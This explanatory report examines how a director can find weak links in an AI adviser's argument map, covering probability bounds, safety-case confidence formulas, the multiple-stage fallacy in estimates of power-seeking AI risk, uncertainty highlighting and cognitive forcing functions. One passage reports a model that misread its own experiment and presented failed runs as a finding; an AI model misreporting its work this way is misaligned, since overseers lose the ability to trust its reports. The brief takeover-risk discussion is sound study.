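A director who has time to check only one box on the adviser's map will want to check the weakest link, the premise or inference whose failure would most threaten the conclusion. To find it, the director needs to know how the claims combine as well as the number beside each one. "Publication will win foreign cooperation" has the lowest number, 0.3, but the director could cross it out and still have a case for publishing. Crossing out "the institute can fix the flaws in time", at 0.6, would remove the main reason to publish.

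### Premises that all have to hold

For publication to improve the method, outsiders must check it (0.9), they must find flaws (0.8), and the institute must fix the flaws in time (0.6). If these premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432

Each premise is more likely true than false, but all three together are more likely to fail than to hold.

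These premises are not really independent, since outsiders can't find flaws in a method they haven't checked. The calculation can still be right, depending on what the adviser meant by its numbers. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If 0.8 is the chance that outsiders find flaws once they check, and 0.6 is the chance that the institute can fix what they find, then 0.432 is exact. But if 0.8 is the overall chance that outsiders find flaws, it already includes the chance that nobody checks. Multiplying by 0.9 would count that chance twice, so the better answer would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The director can't tell which was meant if the box shows only a number.

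The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much we can conclude without assuming independence. His main result, which Patrick Suppes had proved first, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). It defines the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion is at most as uncertain as all the premises' uncertainties added together:

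U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + U(premise 3)

Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, so if the step from the premises is valid, the probability that publication will improve the method is at least 0.3. This is because the conclusion can be false only if some premise is false, and the chance of a false premise is highest, at 0.7, when the premises never fail together. If they fail together as often as possible, the chance that all three hold rises from 0.3 to 0.6. For the 0.9 and 0.8 premises alone, the range would be 0.7 to 0.8. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, by Wallmann and Kleiter, discusses how the range usually widens as an argument gets longer.

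For very long arguments, the bound may guarantee nothing. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* cites the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. The premises "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Each premise has an uncertainty of 0.001, so the 1,000 uncertainties add up to 1 and the bound is zero.

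An argument can avoid this if it doesn't need all its premises. In another of Adams and Levine's examples, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey report that they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer, but "at least 600 are Democrats" would still be true if 29 of the answers were wrong. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a refined version of the bound guarantees nothing about the exact claim but gives the looser one a probability of at least 0.79.

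To find the premise that matters most, the director can work out how fast the result rises as one premise becomes more probable and the others stay the same. We can call this the premise's leverage. When premises multiply, the leverage of each is the product of the others:

- "The institute can fix the flaws in time": 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- "Outsiders will find flaws": 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- "Outsiders will check the method": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

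Raising the 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore add 0.072 to the result, while raising the 0.9 to 1 would add 0.048. The least probable premise has the most leverage in a product because each premise's leverage is the product divided by that premise's probability.

### Adding a separate reason and an objection

Foreign cooperation and a better method are convergent reasons, so the adviser's case collapses only if both fail. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is

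1 − (1 − 0.432) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.60

The stronger reason now has more leverage. A reason makes a difference only when the other one fails, so its leverage is the probability that the other fails. This is 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 for a better method and 1 − 0.432 ≈ 0.57 for foreign cooperation.

The answer changes again if the director compares single boxes instead of whole reasons. The foreign cooperation box then has the most leverage, at 0.57, even though it belongs to the weaker reason. The leverage of "the institute can fix the flaws in time" is now 0.72 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50.

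The figure of 0.60 is probably too high, because both reasons depend on outsiders taking an interest. If foreign partners would cooperate only when the method also improved, their cooperation would add nothing and the chance would be 0.43. If we assume nothing about how the claims depend on each other, the chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 given the four numbers on the map.

These calculations leave out the objection missing from the map. If there is a 0.5 chance that developers train their models on the tests and thereby cancel the benefits, the chance of a lasting benefit falls to about 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30.

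This objection has a leverage of 0.60, because the result would rise by that much if the danger went from certain to impossible. Allowing for the objection halves the leverage of everything else, to 0.28 for foreign cooperation and 0.25 for fixing the flaws. The objection therefore has the most influence on the decision, but the adviser never supplied a number for it, so a program that searched the map for its weakest link could not find the objection.

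### Whether an argument is as strong as its weakest part

The philosopher John Pollock took the weakest link more literally in *Degrees of justification*, where he endorsed the principle that an argument justifies its conclusion only as much as its weakest part allows. He also denied that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more than the stronger one alone.

We can put the map's numbers into Pollock's rules for comparison, although his degrees of justification are not probabilities. The three linked premises together get 0.6, the lowest of their values. Foreign cooperation adds nothing, so the whole case also gets 0.6. This matches the earlier 0.60 only by coincidence.

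The choice of rule can change the result considerably. In an example from *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give results from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how the claims support the conclusion. The table shows how the result varies for probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Rule | Result | Claim with the most leverage |
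|---|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Add the uncertainties (Adams's bound) | At least 0.30 | All equal |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the probabilities | 0.43 | The 0.6 |
| All are needed, and they fail together as far as possible | Take the lowest | 0.60 | Only the 0.6 |
| Each covers a third of the problem | Take the average | 0.77 | All equal |
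| Each is enough alone, and they fail together as far as possible | Take the highest | 0.90 | Only the 0.9 |
| Each is enough alone, and they are independent | Multiply the uncertainties | 0.99 | The 0.9 |

Programs such as Graphionale draw linked premises as separate arrows, so a reader cannot tell whether the right result is 0.43 or 0.99.

In terms of probability, Pollock's rules are correct when claims fail together as much as possible. One attraction of the rules is that they fit the trust people place in long calculations and proofs, whereas multiplying gives a chain of 100 steps, each 99 percent certain, a probability of only 37 percent. But the weakest-link rule would also give "no ticket will win" a value of 0.999, so a theory that uses it needs some other way to reject that conclusion. And two witnesses who have never met but name the same suspect surely count for more than one.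 Multiplying is the better rule for the institute's three premises because they can fail for different reasons. For example, a staff shortage could stop the institute from fixing flaws no matter how many outsiders check the method.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplying probabilities or adding uncertainties throughout a safety case, but stopped because both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of almost any large argument, whatever its structure. They still recommend multiplying where each claim depends on the success of the one before. In the published safety case about AI and hacking, operators must detect a new attack (48 percent), revise the safety case (81 percent) and take the system offline (56 percent). Multiplying these gives a 22 percent chance that all three steps succeed. The uncertainties add up to more than 100 percent, so adding them gives a minimum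 chance of zero.

### Calculations that hide a bad premise

Engineers have proposed many other formulas for confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They altered the inventors' published examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found a case where the results did not make sense for nine of the formulas, and had no suitable example to alter for the other three.

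One method scores how well the evidence supports a claim, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about each, and the claim that the system was safe scored 0.80. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the system. Next they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.08, and the method rejected the system.

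Another method's result hardly changed with confidence that the list of hazards was complete. At 85 percent confidence in the list, the method gave 89 percent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1 percent, the method still gave 86 percent confidence in safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures. They multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete, so doubt about the list lowers the result. This answers the second example well. For the hazard with worthless evidence, they say reviewers must judge every claim true before calculating anything, so the review would have stopped at the bad claim. But reviewers would then have to notice the bad claim without help from the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including theirs, are not very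 sensitive to one poor claim among many. They suggest multiplying probabilities or adding uncertainties as an extra check, because a low number strongly affects both.

The two sides also disagree about how much it matters how an argument is divided into claims. If a conclusion rests on two claims at 95 and 50 percent, the average is 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because engineers should divide an argument where it naturally separates and adjust the numbers when they do.

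Splitting a premise into several boxes can leave the product of the probabilities unchanged but change which box has the lowest one. Suppose the adviser had split "the institute can fix the flaws in time" into claims about staff, money and time, each with a probability of about 0.84 if the ones before it hold. The product would still be 0.43, but the least probable linked premise would now be "outsiders will find flaws", at 0.8. A director who checked the premise with the lowest number would check a different claim, though nothing about the institute had changed. Such a split seems less contrived when a language model draws the map, since the model chooses the boxes and may choose differently on the next run.

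The input numbers are also rough. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated how well premises supported a conclusion on a five-point scale. When they saw the same premises again, their ratings typically changed by 0.6 to 1 point. If the adviser's 0.6 could as easily be 0.5 or 0.7, the product could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.50, so reporting it as 0.432 implies far too much precision.

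Graydon and Holloway warn that "the seductive appearance of computational rigor" may lead people to trust nonsense. Here arithmetic, rather than boxes and arrows, would create the illusion of rigor. They show that the formulas can go wrong, but they didn't test whether the formulas mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby don't report a trial showing that reviewers decide better with their method, either.

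### When a map creates too much doubt

Calculating with a map can also make a good argument look bad. If twelve linked premises each have a probability of 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.28. That figure might lead a director into underreliance, rejecting sound advice that would have seemed convincing as a paragraph.

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called a version of this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, so his chance of passing all six was about 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump's chance of passing the other two was 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

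Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways. First, people judge a late stage by how it looks from the start, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. For example, a candidate who has won most of the early contests is stronger than anyone expected. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the number of stages grows. Six stages at 0.97 multiply to 0.83, but a cautious person who writes 0.8 for each will get 0.26.

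The same worry arose over a prominent estimate of the danger from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). Carlsmith split the possibility that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The product was about 5 percent in the first draft, from 2021, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Six equal probabilities multiply to 5 percent if each is about 0.61, and to 13 percent if each is 0.71, so slightly underestimating every premise could have cut the answer by more than half.

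In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares used a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Soares gave 85 percent to advanced AI systems with goals becoming feasible, 95 percent to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 95 percent to the dangerous ones disempowering humanity. These multiply to 77 percent, which Soares suspected was still too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But Soares also thought the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and this 77 percent reflected real disagreement about AI, so the method can explain only part of the gap.

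Some critics objected to how Carlsmith divided the question. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that listing what must happen for a catastrophe biases readers towards low estimates, and that one could instead ask what must happen for humanity to reach safety. If safety needs many things to go right, multiplying their probabilities makes safety look unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which listing many separate routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. For example, six independent routes at 0.2 each give a 74 percent chance that at least one happens.

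Others defended the method. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate about cryonics an egregious example of the fallacy. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied on Yudkowsky's post that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that no other route seemed nearly as likely. He also said that before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more cases where it had failed. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. But another reader thought Kaufman had probably still adjusted too little, because few people can imagine 30 stages, each in a world where all the earlier ones went well.

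Multiplying is correct if the probabilities are conditional and the outcome requires every stage. Whether people's answers are too low on average is a question about psychology, and one surprising election is weak evidence that they are. A director can at least check for the problem by estimating the probability of the whole claim before looking at the parts. If the direct estimate is 0.8 and the product is 0.28, one of them needs revising.

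An adviser can also shrink an objection by choosing how to divide it into stages. The danger of publishing could be split into four steps: developers notice the tests, train on them, get inflated scores, and persuade customers to rely on those scores. If each step has a probability of 0.7, the four multiply to 0.24, less than half of the 0.5 used above. The chance of a lasting benefit would then rise from 0.30 to 0.46, even though the director would have learned nothing new about developers.

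### The link most worth investigating

Leverage measures how much the director would gain by making a claim more likely, for example by hiring engineers to fix flaws. Investigating a claim, by contrast, may lower its probability as well as raise it, and helps only if some possible result would change the decision.

Suppose the director will publish only if the chance of a lasting benefit is at least 0.55. With the objection included, the chance is 0.30, so for now the director will not publish. The table shows what would happen if the director could settle one question for certain.

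| Question | Chance of lasting benefit if the answer is good | If the answer is bad | Could the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the institute fix the flaws in time? | 0.40 | 0.15 | No |
| Will publication win foreign cooperation? | 0.50 | 0.22 | No |
| Will the benefits survive what developers do? | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |

Only the question about developers is worth investigating on its own. But a director who relied on the adviser's map would start from 0.60 and plan to publish. Bad news about fixing flaws would lower that to 0.30 and reverse the decision, so investigating the 0.6 would seem sensible.

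Investigating a claim with a low probability may also be no use. If foreign cooperation depended on a coin toss, no research beforehand would improve on 0.5. A claim at 0.9 may be a better one to investigate if the number is a guess and a few phone calls could test it. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend comparing the cost of evidence with the confidence it adds.

Sometimes the best thing to investigate is a factor that affects several claims at once. In an invented example from the same report, a faulty program passes its tests 33 percent of the time, largely because the standard for judging the results, which comes from the program's specification, is unreliable. If engineers first confirm that the specification can be tested properly, the figure drops to 13 percent. In the institute's decision, outsiders' interest similarly affects whether they check the method, whether they find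 flaws and whether foreign partners cooperate. Asking a few outsiders how interested they are would therefore help assess three boxes on the map, even though interest itself has no box.

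## Marking weak links on the map

An adviser could mark the weak links on its map so the director doesn't have to work out which boxes to check. This helps only if the marks are in the right places and the director still looks at the unmarked boxes. Tests of marks on code, AI reasoning and medical images show both conditions are hard to meet.

### Ways to mark doubt

The simplest mark is a colour or line style, such as a dashed border around every claim below some level of confidence. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, showed 30 programmers several ways of marking doubtful code. Almost all disliked exact percentages, which they found hard to interpret. Some liked darker and lighter shading because it showed them where to look first. The programmers generally disliked a single score for the whole code because it didn't help them find the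 errors.

A map needs separate marks for doubtful premises and doubtful inferences. ReasonDiag, the tool presented in *When the Chain Breaks*, makes this distinction for AI reasoning. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. When users click a red step, they see either the evidence for and against the claim or the premises behind the faulty inference.

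ReasonDiag also puts a red outline around any step that depends on an earlier error, even if the step looks correct. One user began at the outlined answer to an arithmetic problem and followed the red lines back to the mistake, where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the thousands digit. In another case, a model wrote that it wasn't sure of some baseball statistics, then treated them as settled a few steps later. A map that included only the later step would leave out the doubt.

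Other marks show how much a claim matters. ReasonDiag draws larger circles for more influential steps. An adviser could also rank its premises by how much the case for its conclusion would weaken if each were false, or let the director cross out a box and see what changes. In the program by Pang and colleagues, users can delete part of the reasoning and have the model update its answer.

A map that recalculates has to treat a crossed-out claim as false, not just drop it. On the institute's map, the chance of at least one benefit from publication is 0.60. If the director crosses out the claim that the institute can fix the flaws in time, that chance should fall to 0.30, because the method won't improve and only foreign cooperation remains. A program that deleted the claim instead would multiply the other two premises, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and raise the chance of a benefit to 0.80, so the director's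 objection would make the advice look better.

### The institute's map with marks

The table describes a marked version of the institute's map, using invented evidence. A solid border means someone has found evidence for the claim, a dashed border means there is a specific reason to doubt it, and a grey border means nobody has checked it.

| Part of the map | Mark | Reason for the mark | Chance of a benefit if this part fails |
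|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will check the method (0.9) | Solid border | Three outside groups have asked to see it | 0.30 |
| Outsiders will find flaws that the institute missed (0.8) | Grey border | Nobody has looked for evidence | 0.30 |
| The institute can fix the flaws in time (0.6) | Dashed border | The last repair took twice as long as planned | 0.30 |
| Publication will win foreign cooperation (0.3) | Dashed border | Two of three possible partners declined | 0.43 |
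| Arrow from "publication will improve the method" to the conclusion | Dashed arrow | There is no premise about damage from publication | 0.30 |
| How will developers respond to the published tests? | Empty box | The adviser gave no answer | Could be 0 |

The first three premises tie in the last column because they are linked. A ranked list could put the premise with probability 0.6 first, since it is the most likely of the three to fail. The empty box has no probability, so a program can't rank it. An accurate label for the conclusion is a range from 0 to 0.60, depending on what developers do.

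### Where the marks come from

The adviser could mark its own map according to its stated confidence in each claim. This takes little work, but Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research showing that the certainty a model expresses doesn't necessarily match the facts. The adviser could instead use the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote, but a low probability may mean only that there were many good ways to continue. For instance, a programmer can give a new variable almost any name, so the model may assign a low probability to the name it chose even if the name is fine.

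The adviser could also answer the same question many times and mark the claims that change between runs. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty about individual phrases, notes that a model's apparent uncertainty is lowest when it repeats the same false claim every time. If the adviser always assumes that the institute can repair its tests quickly, repeated runs won't reveal the mistake.

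A separate program can check the claims instead. ReasonDiag tested its checker on 13 long pieces of AI reasoning, in which annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences.

| Error detector | Share of errors found | Share of flagged sentences that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 66% | 43% |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 4% | 5% |

Newer models may do better, but the gap between the two prompts shows how much the results depend on the instructions. ReasonDiag's false alarms are partly deliberate. It flags a claim if its web search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence, and it flags an inference if there is any unstated assumption. The premises in the institute's map are forecasts and the arrows depend on unstated premises, so ReasonDiag would probably mark most of the map red, and a director would learn little from it.

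Choosing which claims matter most is a different skill from finding errors. *GPO* (2025) describes a method for improving AI reasoning that picks out a critical step. Fifty students saw that step alongside three random ones, and between 44 and 88 percent chose the same step, depending on the problem, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. But the students may have chosen the step that looked important, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

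Models can misjudge what matters in real work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own results. The model ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Ranking the premises of an argument is a different task, but an adviser that made a similar mistake would point the director to the wrong box.

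Human reviewers can also mark weak links, but they are slow and miss some. The two reviewers who searched safety arguments for fallacies each missed many that the other found.

### Whether highlights help people find errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues had their 30 programmers correct three pieces of code by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each piece. Each programmer saw one piece without highlights, one with highlights on the parts to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on the parts a programmer would probably change. Across all the code, both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters.

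| Average result | No highlights | Improbable parts | Parts likely to need changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting the improbable parts didn't help. Many of these highlights fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a new definition. Programmers were faster when the highlights marked parts likely to need changes than when they marked improbable parts, and rated those highlights as more useful. They also added less code than without highlights. The differences in tests passed are large but could be due to chance, and the time saved compared with no highlights narrowly missed statistical significance.

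The useful highlights marked whatever at least four of six programmers had changed when correcting the same code beforehand. A director could get marks this good only if several reviewers had already studied the same map, and the director could then ask them what was wrong with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of programmers' edits, but acknowledge that it wouldn't learn to mark mistakes that programmers usually miss.

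Experiments on marks in AI answers have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one study in which highlights helped people catch errors. It also cites research in which marks on individual words reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them match their reliance to the AI's accuracy.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty marks on words, on relations and on the whole answer. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on relations, the closest equivalent of marks on a map's arrows, didn't change how often people agreed. But people who saw them were less confident in their own final answers, clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. A director might likewise treat the adviser's dashed lines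 as a substitute for looking things up.

### Boxes without a mark

The main objection to highlights is that people may assume everything else is fine. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied a program that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. Twenty trained readers examined 60 cases with the program's marks and decided which patients to recall for further tests, while 19 others examined the same cases without the program. Half of the cases had cancer. The researchers had chosen them so that the program missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking the wrong place in 11.

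| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the program recalled less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54 percent without it, still a clear difference. Readers with the program also recalled fewer healthy patients whose X-rays had no marks. We would expect both results if readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that the patient was healthy.

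The two groups may also have differed from the start, because Alberdi and colleagues added the second group later and couldn't assign readers at random. Readers without the program scored nine points higher even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. If we subtract it as a rough correction, the program still seems to have lowered readers' scores on unmarked cancers by 12 to 16 points.

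Readers had reason to trust unmarked X-rays. All 20 who used the program had taken part in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers. The program put about two marks on an average case, so a case with none stood out as probably healthy. The earlier trial found that the marks had no significant effect on readers' average accuracy, but an average can hide harm in the few cases where the program marks nothing.

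Some readers don't seem to have noticed that the program was missing far more cancers than before. Ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Compared with the trial, four of them thought the program had missed the same share of cancers, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting. A director whose adviser has usually marked the right boxes might also fail to notice when it stops doing so.

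Some of the programmers in the more recent experiment on code also took unmarked parts to be correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". But their edits don't show that highlights made them leave more of the unmarked code alone. When the highlights marked likely changes, programmers left the other parts unchanged 87 percent of the time. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that they left those same parts unchanged about as often when nothing was highlighted. The programmers knew the code was faulty and could run tests on it, so they had more reason to keep looking than a director with a tidy map.

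ReasonDiag makes the problem worse by colouring steps green when it finds no error in them. Since it misses about a fifth of errors, some of the green steps are wrong. *SpanUQ* recommends avoiding any design that implies someone has checked the unmarked text. The grey borders on the institute's map follow this advice. The director could also check one or two unmarked boxes at random each time and keep a count of how many are wrong.

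### What highlights leave out

Highlights can't mark a claim that isn't on the map. In the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, one piece of code lacked instructions for a special case. Three of the nine programmers with the useful highlights fixed what was highlighted but missed the gap. Three of ten with the other highlights and two of 11 with none also missed it, so the highlights probably didn't cause the oversight, but they didn't prevent it. The researchers suggest adding margin notes where something is likely to be missing, much like the empty box on the institute's map.

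Readers of AI reasoning have the same difficulty. *Critical or Compliant?* found that omitted steps were the hardest errors for readers to detect, perhaps because they assumed the missing steps were too obvious to mention. People who missed an error trusted the reasoning about as much as they trusted reasoning without errors.

When an AI adviser marks the weak links on its own map, its marks determine where the director will look. The first version of Pang and colleagues' program requested confirmation at every step, which users found exhausting. The final version requests it only where the model flags a need for clarification. This sensibly saves effort, but it gives users no prompt to question a claim that the model should have flagged but didn't.

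The adviser could also draw attention to a weakness that hardly matters. Suppose it marks only foreign cooperation, at 0.3. The director looks into it, rejects it, and still has a 0.43 chance of a better method. After removing this flaw, the director may feel that the rest of the advice has passed a serious review. An adviser that simply marked the lowest number would have the same effect without intending it. To guard against this, the institute could have a colleague or a different model mark an unmarked copy of the map, then start its review with the boxes where the two sets of marks disagree.

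## Making reviewers think before they accept

Highlights show a director where to look, but the director can still accept the advice without thinking about it. An interface could instead require some thought first, for example by hiding the adviser's recommendation until the director has written down an answer. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function.

### From medicine to AI advice

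The idea of a forcing function comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from biased thinking or putting the facts together badly rather than lack of knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases, but a forcing function acts while the doctor is deciding. It might be a checklist, a pause called a diagnostic time-out, or a rule that the doctor must first exclude another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

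They suspect that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely analyse each explanation it gives. Simply having an explanation can improve that impression. A forcing function is meant to interrupt the habit of relying on it.

### The experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested both answers and was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could spot the mistake by looking carefully at the photo.

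Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that estimated how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs used the same explanation but delayed it. In one, people had to click a button to see it. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

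| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed both of the AI's wrong choices | – | 30% | 26% |

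Forcing clearly reduced overreliance in choosing the ingredient, from 64 to 48 percent. Overreliance in the whole decision fell from 30 to 26 percent, which could be chance. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from its mistakes.

Forcing didn't improve overall performance either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so we can calculate from the table that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with the forcing designs. The paper doesn't test this difference, and it may be due to chance, but we would expect it if forcing also made people reject some good advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell whether deciding first works better than waiting.

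According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings show a weaker pattern. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust, preference and difficulty didn't differ significantly. The abstract's stronger claim comes from correlations. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, which could happen with any design because people who trust a system follow more of its advice.

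Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking. In that half of the sample, overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77 to 57 percent. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 percent, but not significantly. When the AI was wrong, though, both halves found the right ingredient much more often, up from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent respectively. On the whole decision, only the half with a high need for cognition improved significantly. The researchers don't report a test of whether forcing helped one half more than the other, so the evidence that it widens the gap between them is weak. People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated the two about the same.

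Forcing reviewers to think first doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that people can check whether a photo shows a plate of rice by looking again, but they can't check a forecast about a patient that way.

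### Questions about an AI system's plan

Like an argument map, a plan has several parts that a reviewer could question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, each with the plan the model had followed. Three plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the writing. After a first look, people either answered a forcing question or clicked "Proceed", and then wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error or, for the two sound plans, raised no problem.

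One group answered a forcing question about what the AI had assumed in choosing a particular step. They had to do this for at least one step, either picking from a short list of possible assumptions or writing their own. For the other forcing question, a second group named the most critical step in the plan and described what would happen if it failed or changed, which is much like searching an argument map for its weakest link. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

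Overreliance (accepting a plan with an error) was lowest among people given the assumptions question and highest among those given the what-if question. These two groups differed to a statistically significant degree, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from people given no forcing question. The test also treated each person's three judgments as if they came from three different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

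Looking for assumptions may have worked better than looking for the weakest link partly because the assumptions question also gave people hints. One planted error was a step that played up the praise in a set of product reviews, many of which were complaints. The list of assumptions for that step included the ideas that keeping the team confident matters most and that a balanced view is more persuasive. Anyone who opened that list had a good chance of spotting the problem. The what-if question had the same general wording for every plan and contained no such hints.

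If the aim was to find a weak link, the what-if question was also the wrong one, because a critical step can be sound. On the institute's map, a director might choose "outsiders will check the method" as the most critical premise, since nothing else can happen without it, and then spend ten minutes imagining that it fails, even though it is 90 percent likely to be true. It would be better to ask reviewers for a step that is both important and doubtful.

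One of the planted errors was a missing step. The task was to summarise a council meeting for the mayor, including any action items, but the plan had no step for action items. The paper doesn't report how often each group noticed this. Even a good result for the assumptions group would be hard to interpret, because one of the options for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". The what-if group had to choose the critical step from a list of the plan's steps, so the missing one wasn't among the choices.

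### A statistical model that contradicts the headline

Ghosh and colleagues also analysed accuracy with a model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person and for differences between people and tasks. Their main result was that the assumptions group was the most accurate, but this model seems to show the opposite. The odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions question as with no question. The paper nevertheless describes the model as consistent with the main result.

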